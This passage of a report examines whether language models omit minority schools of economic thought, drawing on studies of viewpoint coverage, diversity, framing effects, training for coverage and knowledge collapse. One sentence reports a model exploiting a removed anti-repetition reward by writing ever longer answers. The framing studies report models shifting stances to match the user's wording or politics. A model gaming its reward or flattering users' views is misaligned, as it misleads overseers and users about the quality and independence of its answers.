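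The pass mark should be relative, because adherents will reject some of each other's texts too. A model could reasonably pass if judges accept its texts at most 10 percentage points less often than those of real adherents. But a relative standard is not enough on its own, as the vegans in the British study show. If Austrians accepted only 40% of real Austrian texts because they could not agree on what counts as Austrian, a model could pass with 30%. So the test should count only if judges accept a clear majority of the real texts and reject most of the deliberately faulty ones.

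It also matters how the researchers establish that the gap is small. Suppose ten judges read one text of each kind, and seven accept the real one but only four accept the model's. That is a gap of 30 points, but with so few judgments it is not statistically significant, and a careless researcher might report that adherents could not tell the difference. The researchers should instead have to show that the true gap is unlikely to exceed 10 points. If judges accept 70% of real texts and the model is in fact equally good, then for an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% level, the number of judgments needed for each kind of text is about

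$$n = \frac{2\times 0.7\times 0.3\times(1.64+0.84)^2}{0.10^2}\approx 260$$

Thirty judges who each read nine texts by the model and nine by real adherents would supply 270 judgments of each kind. One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, as do different people's judgments of the same text, so 40 or 50 judges for each school would be safer. If each judge also read five texts by mainstream economists and five faulty ones, the 28 texts, at about 500 words each including follow-ups, would total 14,000 words, or roughly an hour of reading. This is a lot to ask of busy economists but not unrealistic, especially if they are paid.

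Judges might still accept a model because it reproduces a stereotype. A model that always gives the textbook Austrian answer could seem more Austrian than real adherents of the school, who have doubts and odd opinions. If judges accepted the model's texts noticeably more often than the real ones, researchers should check for this. Adherents might also reject a fair account because it admits a weakness they would rather not discuss. The sentences they mark would help with both problems, and would show a developer whether the model tends to dilute a school's claims or borrow premises from another.

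The test covers only the answers a model gives when asked for a school's view, so it measures what Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. A model could pass it and still leave both schools out of its default answers.

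## Which viewpoints appear in an answer, and what widens the range

A minister who has never heard of post-Keynesian or Austrian economics will see those views only if a model includes them without being asked. Researchers measure the range of views in an answer by its viewpoint coverage, the share of the reasonable positions on a question that it includes. In a test with 1,208 American raters, eight models' answers covered between 35% and 41% of the positions that the raters held. Asking a model for several views usually widens the range, which suggests that the model can produce views that it leaves out by default.

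### Coverage and validity

To measure coverage, researchers collect the positions that people hold on a question, match the positions in a model's answer to this reference set, and compute the share that the answer includes. In Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, coverage has a companion measure called validity:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|} \qquad\qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

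Here $H$ is the reference set, $M$ is the set of positions in the model's answer, and the bars denote the number of members in a set. Validity is the share of the stated positions held by at least one person in the reference group. Without this measure, a model could appear pluralistic by listing every position it could generate.

In this example, the reference set is the five schools' accounts of 8% inflation. A model's answer correctly describes the New Keynesian account and why MMT economists prefer public investment to higher interest rates. It also wrongly attributes to Austrians the view that the central bank should keep rates low so that firms can invest. Two of the answer's three positions match the reference set, so its coverage is 2/5 (40%) and its validity is 2/3 (67%).

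Both scores depend on how strict the matching is. If the model adds that disputes over wages and profits "can add to inflation", a lenient judge will count this as Hein's theory, and coverage rises to 60% and validity to 75%. A strict judge will treat it as a weakened version that Hein would not accept, so coverage stays at 40% and validity falls to 50%. A high coverage score therefore doesn't rule out flattening unless adherents of each school did the matching.

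Models do not reliably match answers to viewpoints. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that they tend to overcount the distinct viewpoints in a collection of arguments. A model acting as judge might therefore credit an answer with two schools when the answer only states one school's view twice. Wu and Bodhwani advise researchers to remove duplicates and to check automatic judges against people, especially on views that the judge may not know well.

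### How a reference set can leave out a school

An incomplete reference set can make an answer look worse for including a minority school. An answer that correctly states the New Keynesian and post-Keynesian accounts has 40% coverage and 100% validity when measured against all five schools.

If a panel of mainstream economists supplies the reference set instead, it contains two positions, which are to raise interest rates at once or to wait for the supply shocks to fade. The answer includes one of the two, so coverage is 50%. Validity also drops to 50%, because nobody on the panel holds Hein's view. If the model deleted its paragraph on Hein, coverage would stay the same and validity would return to 100%. A developer who trained a model on these two scores would therefore teach it to omit Hein's school.

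Researchers have built reference sets without experts in several ways. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) takes people's comments from natural discussions and breaks them into separate claims. This could pick up views that a panel would miss, but only if someone in the discussion held them. In the literature that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, every work that measured coverage used a general population as its reference, rather than a country or a subgroup. Nobody seems to have built a reference set from the schools within a discipline.

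### Eight models and sixty questions

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the public define the positions. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on political subjects such as healthcare and climate policy and 45 on broader ones such as work, religion and family. The 1,208 participants were broadly representative of the US population. Each took three questions, wrote a short statement of their view, and rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they represented that view. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

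The researchers grouped participants who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4, or "mostly represented". People who held a view therefore judged whether the answer stated it, which is a major advantage over having a model judge.

The average score across models was 0.39. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, so the models typically covered the equivalent of a little over two. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score only to 0.69. DeepSeek V3 scored highest overall but lowest on the political questions, and Google's Gemma 3 scored significantly below average overall.

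Each viewpoint counts equally in these scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it. They found six viewpoints on gun control, so an answer covering only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would get an unweighted score of 0.33 but a weighted score of 0.66. Weighting makes sense when there are many rare opinions, but small schools then barely affect the result, since omitting a view held by 1% of people lowers the score by only 0.01.

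The weighted scores also show that low coverage affects large groups as well as minorities. A model that satisfied just the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. Models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more within large groups, which makes it harder to reach an average of 4. If so, some of the low coverage reflects disagreement about what counts as being represented rather than an omission by the model.

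OvertonBench would need different participants to be a good test for schools of economics. About 60 people answered each question. If 1% of Americans held a post-Keynesian view of inflation, there would be a 55% chance that none of the 60 did ($0.99^{60}\approx 0.55$), and one or two people who did would be unlikely to form a group of their own. Votes also don't record people's reasons, so Hein, Nersisyan and Wray, and Roberts could end up in one group because they all oppose higher interest rates.

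Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings. Its rankings of the models correlated well with the human ones (0.88), but its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average. Predicting each rating from the participant's average rating of the other seven answers was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.70. The automatic judge may be good enough to roughly compare models on familiar questions.

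### Neutral answers can leave views out

An answer can be politically neutral because it gives one centrist view and omits the rest. An answer that covers more views may look more slanted, because readers notice the ones they dislike. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested this by comparing their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of the same models. On the 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between coverage and the slant score was −0.41, where a negative slant score means a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage but ranked second most slanted in the earlier study.

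The comparison includes only seven models, and with so few, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of a general trade-off. But o4-mini shows that a model can do well on one measure and not the other, so reducing slant does not guarantee better coverage.

Researchers can also test how far a model will move from its default lean when asked. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, asked models to write essays on 62 statements from the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to liberal. They first assigned the models no role, then told them to write from eight extreme positions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the stance of each essay. The researchers then measured how much of the political map each model's essays covered,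 an area they call the model's Overton window.

| Model | Default economic position | Default social position | Share of the map covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Left (−5.1) | Liberal (−5.1) | 67.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Left (−6.2) | Liberal (−6.3) | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | Centre (−0.4) | Liberal (−3.2) | 56.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Left (−6.6) | Liberal (−6.9) | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Centre (−1.4) | Centre (1.2) | 1.3% |

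A model's default position is a poor guide to its range of viewpoints. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 1.0 Pro had similar defaults, but GPT-5-mini covered more than twice as much of the map. DeepSeek R1 had a centrist default and hardly moved from it. OpenAI's and Meta's models mostly had larger windows with each generation, while their defaults moved left.

Most of the 27 models did not produce essays that combined free-market economics with social liberalism, or essays that were strongly authoritarian. Many Austrian economists are both free-market and socially liberal, so a model that expresses a narrow range of positions might also struggle to argue their case. The test can't establish this because it measured stances, not reasons. The models are also at least a year old, and the trend towards wider ranges may have continued.

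### Answers compared with web pages

A minister who doesn't ask a model might search the web instead. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the two. They asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways, which produced 1.7 million answers, and had another model break the answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and computed

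$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse. If a model gave each of the five accounts of inflation a fifth of the time, $D$ would be 5. If it gave the New Keynesian account 80% of the time and the others 5% each, $D$ would be about 2.2, even though all five appear.

Newer releases gave more diverse claims in most model families, but every model's claims were less diverse than those in the top 40 Google results for the same topic. GPT-5 came closest, with an average diversity of 2,621 against 3,110 for the web pages. Giving models pages from a search before they answered raised diversity by about 657 from a starting point of 940. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more and so repeat the most common claims.

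The finding about size is surprising given the evidence that larger models learn more about obscure subjects. A large model may well have learned more about post-Keynesian economics than a small one and still mention it less often. Wright and colleagues did not test this, and the number of claims is only loosely related to the number of schools. A model's measured diversity would rise if it added a hundred facts about energy prices and supply chains, even if all of them were compatible with New Keynesian economics.

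How much search helps also depends on the pages it finds. When Wright and colleagues compared topics from different countries, diversity rose most where the search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73). For five of eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language, and no country showed the reverse. If a search for "inflation" returns mainly explanations by central banks and newspapers, it may add many claims without adding any heterodox school.

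### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

The best-known evidence that models give narrow answers comes from creative tasks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each. Like Gürdal and Torul, they measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. In the paper's most prominent example, nearly all the models' metaphors about time seemed to describe it as either a river or a weaver.

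These numbers mean little without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different requests. Two answers about time will be more similar to each other than to a description of a phone case, even if they express quite different ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline by pairing original answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 about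 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas, a much smaller gap than in the comparison with random pairs.

New data did not support the claim about two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 81%, a sculptor in 18%, a pickpocket in 16% and a weaver in 14%, and there were many rarer comparisons. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers made several comparisons.) In the original models' answers, a river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%. A more cautious version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes two visible regions in a two-dimensional picture and says that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

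The finding that a single idea dominates still holds, and it may be the more relevant one for minority schools. The rare comparisons came mostly from answers that listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in an answer that gave only one. If economic answers follow the same pattern, a model will rarely give a minority school as its only answer but may well include it in a list. This fits Lake and colleagues' finding that tuned models' longer answers combined views that the original models had spread over several shorter ones.

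Neither paper shows that models are less varied than people, because neither compared them with people. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and a group of human writers might do it just as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) did compare models with people, on three other tasks. They split the human answers into two equal sets, then measured the share of answers in one set that had a close match in the other set, and the share that had a close match in an equal number of model answers. The human share was about 89% on each task. For five open models, the average share was 35% when suggesting unusual uses for objects, 39% when naming unrelated words, and 47% when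 writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Between 94% and 98% of the models' answers fell within the range of human answers, so in Wu and Bodhwani's terms, validity was high and coverage was low.

The models fell furthest behind people on answers far from the centre of the human range, which is presumably where a minority school would be among economists' answers. This is only an analogy, because the tasks were creative and the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters. The closest human comparison for economics is still Gürdal and Torul's, in which models voted alike far more often than economists did.

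The two papers also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should preserve variety through training, since users can't be expected to adjust technical settings. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a developer can also change the prompt without involving the user. They tried five other wordings, such as asking for an original metaphor without clichés or telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised diversity on most of the researchers' measures. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%.

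The number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a statistically insignificant change. The share of answers that fitted no clear idea also roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Prompting therefore made the favourite answer less dominant, but the experiment does not establish that it brought in new ideas. Someone seeking a minority school might get only a livelier New Keynesian answer from a general instruction to be original, whereas an instruction to include rival schools at least specifies what is missing.

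### The wording of the question

Users also change a model's answer without meaning to. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (*Framing the Narrative*, 2026) asked ten models about contentious topics in the US, the UK and Australia. In one experiment, they swapped only the loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another, they changed the premise, for example by mentioning either immigration's pressure on public services or its contribution to growth. They scored every answer on a five-point scale.

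Opposing terms moved answers 0.74 points apart on average, and opposing premises moved them 1.14 points apart, each towards the side the wording suggested. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of cases among the seven open models and 4.2% among the three closed ones. The closed models' reversals came mostly from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

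Telling the models the user's politics had a similar effect. Answers to users described as liberal and users described as conservative differed by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6). Describing the user's race, gender, age or education made little difference.

It is reasonable for a question's premises to have some effect on the answer. If a question says that public services are overstretched, a helpful answer will address that. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may reflect engagement with the premise as well as a change of position. The effect of a question's terms is harder to defend, although loaded terms also carry assumptions.

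If schools' vocabularies work like political terms, people who know a school will find its views in a model's answers more easily than people who don't. A post-Keynesian might ask which groups' claims on income are keeping inflation at 8% and how a wage norm could reconcile them. An Austrian might ask how to end a boom built on decades of credit expansion. Both questions contain the school's premises and invite an answer based on them. A minister who reads the newspapers is more likely to ask whether the central bank should raise rates by half a point or three quarters. That question presupposes the mainstream treatment, raising rates, so a model that answers only what was asked will not mention any other.

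No one seems to have tested this with schools of thought, and the specialist's advantage may be smaller than it looks. A model can use a specialist's vocabulary while still reasoning from its usual premises. The specialist may also see fewer views from other schools. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has revealed a belief. An Austrian economist who asks in Austrian terms might get an Austrian answer they agree with, without the New Keynesian objections to it.

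### What happens when developers or users ask for more

Attempts to widen a model's answers help show why they were narrow. If a model includes post-Keynesian economics when asked for several views, it must have learned something about the school in training, so the omission came from how it answers by default. If it still leaves the school out, it may not have learned enough about it.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) compares three ways to widen the range of viewpoints in a model's answers: explicitly asking for several perspectives, combining models tuned to different communities, and training a model with rewards for covering different perspectives. The combined system was Modular Pluralism, in which six small models, each trained on a different collection of perspectives, generate comments on a question and a larger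 model merges them.

The reward was up to 1.5 points for matching the perspectives in a reference set, plus up to 0.3 for not repeating itself and up to 0.2 for using the right format. Each sentence could match only one perspective, so that a vague sentence couldn't count for several. In each round, the model wrote several answers to the same question, and training made the answers that scored above their average more likely.

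The table gives two measures of coverage. The first is a program's average estimate, out of 100, of how fully an answer covers the reference perspectives in Fu and colleagues' test. The second is the score on OvertonBench questions, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge.

| System | Method | Own test | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary prompt | 21.0 | n/a |
| Qwen3-8B | Asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.34 |
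| Qwen3-8B | Trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.43 |
| Modular Pluralism | Six community models combined | 39.2 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.44 |

Asking for several views helped all four small models in the study, but by only 4 to 11 points. Training them for coverage added 24 to 30 points compared with an ordinary prompt. Without special training, GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the OvertonBench questions than any of the trained models. Fu and colleagues did not report how it performed with an ordinary prompt, so it is unclear how much of its performance was due to being asked for several views.

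The large gain from training suggests that the small models could already produce more perspectives than they gave when explicitly asked. But they may instead have learned which kinds of perspectives usually appear in the test's dataset, such as fairness, duty and safety, and how to phrase them. ChatGPT generated the reference perspectives in that dataset, people then reviewed them, and the models trained on other questions from it. On the OvertonBench questions, whose viewpoints came from people, Qwen3-8B gained less but still considerably, going from 0.34 when asked for several views to 0.43 after training.

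The reward can't teach a model to include a school that the reference set leaves out. It also has no penalty for low validity, so a model could add a perspective nobody holds without losing reward, as long as the perspective was distinct from the others and in the right format. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding repetition, the model exploited the change by writing longer and longer answers. For schools of economics, a developer would need to have adherents write the reference positions and to deduct points for positions that no adherent accepts.

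Combining models has a similar limit, because, as Wu and Bodhwani note, no weighting of several models can recover a perspective that is missing from all of them. The pooled score of 0.69 on OvertonBench shows that a combination can cover much more than any single model, but Yang and colleagues found that each additional model contributed less than the one before. Six models trained on six communities would help a post-Keynesian only if one of those communities knew post-Keynesian theory. Fu and colleagues' comparison is also not quite fair to the method, because the combined system used different underlying models from those they trained.

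### A test for the cause of an omission

A researcher could apply the same reasoning to a single school by asking a model about 8% inflation in several steps, each giving it more help than the last. The table shows what each step would indicate if the school's account first appeared correctly there.

| What the model receives | Likely explanation if the account first appears here |
|---|---|
| The minister's question alone | The default already includes the school |
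| A request for the main rival views | The model knew the theory but left it out by default |
| The name of the school | The model had learned the theory but needed a cue to recall it |
| A paper by one of the school's members | The model had not learned the theory well enough |

If the account is still wrong at the last step, the model probably can't reason from the school's premises, and more text about the school may not help. Adherents would have to judge each account's accuracy, since otherwise a token mention or a diluted version would pass the second step. The researcher should also repeat each step many times, because a school that appears in 5% of ordinary answers and 90% of requested ones has a different problem from a school that appears in 5% of both.

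The explanations suggest different remedies. A developer can fix a poor default with an instruction that takes almost no effort to write, or with a reward for coverage. A theory that the model never learned requires better training text or a search that finds the school's own work. At least in the best models, the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested were more often hard to recall than missing. This is a reason to expect that many omissions of well-documented schools would disappear at the second or third step. Small branches within a school, such as the different Marxian theories of inflation, are more likely to need the fourth step.

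### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers decide what the default should be, and some publish their rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version that endorsed "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should help people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

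In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and a user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what that user values. The company also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

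On contested economic questions, these values give clear guidance when the user names a school. Someone who asks for the Austrian case on inflation should get it. The values give less guidance when a minister asks only what to do about inflation. Honesty is a reason to say that economists disagree, and human agency is a reason to let the minister choose between real alternatives. But neither value determines whether a school that 3% of economists support deserves a paragraph, a sentence or nothing.

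Users can partly control which viewpoints appear. A finance ministry could add a standing instruction to give the main schools' answers to every policy question. The experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest that this would bring in some missing views but not all. Naming the schools in the instruction would give the model the cue it needs to recall them, but someone at the ministry would first have to know which schools to list.

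## Whether shared models narrow policy analysis as a whole

Suppose 15 finance ministries ask a model about 8% inflation, and the post-Keynesian account appears in 5% of its answers. The chance that at least one ministry reads about the theory is 54% if each gets an independently drawn answer ($1-0.95^{15}\approx 0.54$), but only 5% if all 15 get the same answer. Each ministry has a 95% chance of missing the theory in both cases. But when the answers are identical, the ministries nearly always miss it together, and no country tries the policy it recommends while the others watch the results.

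That would be an epistemic monoculture, in which many people or institutions draw on sources with similar reasoning and so share the same omissions and errors. Narrow answers alone don't create one, because analysts can ask different questions, use different models or disagree with what they read. One could also arise from broad answers. If every ministry read the same excellent summary of five schools, including a verdict on which is strongest, all 15 might adopt the same policy.

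### What policy institutions use models for

A monoculture of this kind would require analysts to rely on models for their policy options, and there is little evidence yet that they do. Central banks have documented their use of models best, and they mostly describe using them to work with data and text. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, describes how Denmark's central bank analyses job advertisements, Romania's measures sentiment in financial news and Germany's sorts documents. This overview opens the IFC's *Data science in central banking* (2026), a collection from a forum of central bank statisticians. Despite its title, *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report from the Bank for International Settlements to the G20, also deals mainly with statistics, forecasting, payment systems and bank supervision.

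Central banks' use of AI is growing from a low base. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), central banks' economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at an average of three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. But finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reports that over 60% of central bank respondents to a survey said AI tools did not yet support their core operations.

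British ministries publish a good deal about their use of AI. Dunton's *People Survey 2025* (2026) reports that a quarter of the civil servants who answered the 2025 staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Officials in a UK government trial of Microsoft's Copilot used it for tasks such as drafting documents and summarising long emails. The Institute for Government, a think tank, describes two tools that come closer to policy work. Redbox summarises the recommendations in policy papers and had over 1,000 users in two departments by late 2024, and Consult sorts and summarises replies to public consultations. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a parliamentary question about the use of AI in drafting policy advice. The government answered that it had issued guidance and training, which suggests that it expects such use but does not show how common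 it is.

*Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* concludes that the technology plays a "rather insignificant role" in policy analysis at British think tanks, though that may have changed as models improved. The study invited 554 analysts at 94 think tanks to take a survey, and interviewed eight. Claims that legislatures use models for analysis rest mostly on assumption. Parlex, another British tool, helps officials plan a bill's passage through Parliament, but those officials work for ministries rather than Parliament.

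Official figures also miss unofficial use. An interviewee in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* says many officials use ChatGPT on their own phones. Nobody knows how often they ask it for policy advice.

Using language models for clerical work can also narrow analysis. If a trade union submits a post-Keynesian argument for a wage norm to a consultation, a tool that groups replies might file it under "concerned about the cost of living", and the minister would never see the argument. Retrieval could have a similar effect. Araujo and colleagues recommend systems that answer from a chosen collection of documents, partly to prevent invented facts. If a central bank fills the collection with central bank research, its analysts won't find Hein's paper there, but adding heterodox journals would give every analyst easy access to them.

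One early experiment did ask a model for advice. Biancotti and Camassa (2023), in *Loquacity and Visible Emotion*, had ChatGPT write a brief for the Bank of Italy's board on the benefits and risks of such tools in "economics and finance". ChatGPT wrote about the financial sector instead, a narrower subject and probably a more common one in its training text. They called this "statistical drift". Current models are far better, but this kind of drift would be hard to notice in a well-written brief, and if several ministries used the same model, their briefs might drift the same way.

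### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, worked out how easily obtained, conventional answers could narrow what a whole society knows. One of Peterson's examples, according to The Decoder, is a chatbot that replies "monetary policy" when asked what causes inflation. The reply leaves out the other proposed causes, even though it isn't a hallucination. Peterson uses a simulation to explore whether people would still look for them.

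The simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with slightly thicker tails than a normal distribution. Common ideas lie near the centre and rare ones in the tails. (Peterson calls this a metaphor and does not claim that truth has this shape.) Each of 100 rounds works as follows:

1. Each of 25 people estimates, from the results of earlier rounds, how valuable a new piece of knowledge would be.
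2. Each then buys a sample from the full curve, buys a cheaper one from AI, or buys nothing. The AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre.
3. The 100 most recent samples, smoothed into a curve, become public knowledge.
4. Each buyer earns a reward for moving public knowledge closer to the truth. The reward also depends on a personal factor, since some people gain more from new knowledge than others.
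5. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the existing public curve to be the whole range of knowledge and samples from that.

The distance between public knowledge $p$ and the truth $q$ is

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2dx}$$

which is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. People learn what each kind of sample is worth by adjusting their estimate $\hat v$ towards the latest observed gain $I$:

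$$\hat v_t=\hat v_{t-1}+\eta\,(I_{t-1}-\hat v_{t-1})$$

With the default learning rate $\eta$ of 0.05, they close 5% of the gap each round. (Peterson's paper prints the difference the other way round, which would move estimates away from the evidence and is presumably a slip.)

Public knowledge ends up at a distance of 0.09 from the truth when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when AI is discounted by 20%, and 0.40 when it is discounted by 50%. Peterson describes the last result as 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

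People can prevent the collapse if they notice it. As rare knowledge becomes scarcer, finding some of it moves public knowledge further and so brings a larger reward. Those who learn this quickly go back to full samples, and fast enough learning can offset a larger discount. The cut-off also matters a great deal. Cutting a normal distribution at 0.75 standard deviations removes the outermost 45%, while cutting at two removes about 5% and has minimal effect in Peterson's simulation. Without new generations, the tails get thinner but the problem doesn't keep growing.

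Economics may be worse at correcting itself than Peterson's 25 people, who earn more for knowledge that others have neglected. Heise's account of academic hiring suggests that specialising in a neglected school often harms an economist's career. A ministry official who recommends an incomes policy to the minister instead of a rate rise probably faces similar incentives.

However, the simulation assumes that the tails are part of the truth, so removing them makes public knowledge less accurate by definition. It cannot represent a case where a minority school is simply mistaken and forgetting it would bring public knowledge closer to the truth. It works best for schools with at least some correct ideas, such as Minsky's, with its account of how calm periods produce crises.

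Peterson's treatment of generations applies well to minority schools. He mentions ancient authors such as Basilides, whom we know only from texts that denounced and sometimes misrepresented them. An economist who learned about MMT only from the Chicago poll would be in a similar position.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* raises a similar worry, but through a different mechanism. In its model, people who work on their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. When AI solves those problems for them, they no longer make that effort, and the shared stock of knowledge stops growing. According to MIT's summary, moderately accurate AI can be a net benefit in this model, while very accurate AI can push shared knowledge below a threshold, after which it keeps falling. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) responds that this result depends on how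 much people reduce their effort, which the earlier paper did not measure, and on the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is becoming harder to defend.

### Splitting the data among more models

If the problem is that everyone uses one model, using several might help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with models trained on each other's output. They trained one small model on a fixed set of Wikipedia text, or divided the same text equally among 2, 4 or 16 copies of that model. The models then generated new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled this text, divided it among the models again and trained them on it, for ten rounds.

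The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting real text, here Wikipedia passages the models had not trained on. A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but then deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. With a larger model and more data, the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but barely changed how many models were best.

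Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, while text from a different model can correct its errors. In economics, this would favour keeping several models with different training, perhaps including one trained on heterodox journals. But the experiment measured how well tiny models predict Wikipedia text, not whether any viewpoint survived. The training data was also split at random, so no model specialised in one school of thought. Companies don't train new models only on old models' output, although much more human-written text passes on a model's ideas than one might think. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a journalist can take the substance of an article from ChatGPT and write every word by hand, and no AI detector would flag it.

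The number of models is also a poor measure of variety. If one of four models had 85% of the users and the others had 5% each, they would count as only about 1.8 models on the diversity measure used by Hodel and West and by Wright and colleagues. Even four equally popular models add little variety if they give similar answers, and Gürdal and Torul found that models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same one.

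### Which policies models stop mentioning

Post-training may narrow many models in the same direction. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared eight families of open models before and after post-training. They asked each model for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis in 64 wordings, collected 50 answers to each wording, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

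Post-training made models mention renewable energy much more often, and "alternative economic systems" and social or political approaches less often. For the large post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those of the smaller original models. The frequency of mentions rose by a smaller factor. For example, if an original model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, odds 45 times as high would raise this to 92%, or 4.6 times as often.

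This is some of the most direct evidence that post-training can push heterodox economics out of default answers. It is still only a hint, because the label "alternative economic systems" could cover anything from degrowth to socialism. Many prompts also asked for one solution in one sentence, which left little room for a minority view. Asking models to brainstorm before answering restored only some of the lost topics.

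When Peter and colleagues repeated the test on poverty and homelessness, post-training made universal basic income and retraining more common suggestions, and reforms of pensions and of landlords' position rarer. Basic income is hardly a mainstream policy in most countries, so the pattern wasn't simply a move towards the political centre. On climate, the newer commercial models they tested mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open ones, so the favoured policies also change over time.

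The study shows that many models could push a public debate in the same direction. It doesn't show how far people would follow, because it counted what the models wrote and did not track anyone who read it.

### What fifteen similar advisers are worth

A minister with 15 advisers can average their opinions so that individual mistakes partly cancel out. Shared mistakes don't cancel. If each adviser's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the average of $n$ errors has variance $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$. For $m$ fully independent advisers it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisers:

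$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The table applies this to the average correlations between votes in Gürdal and Torul's study.

| Advisers | Average correlation | Effective number out of 15 | Limit, however many there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.653 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
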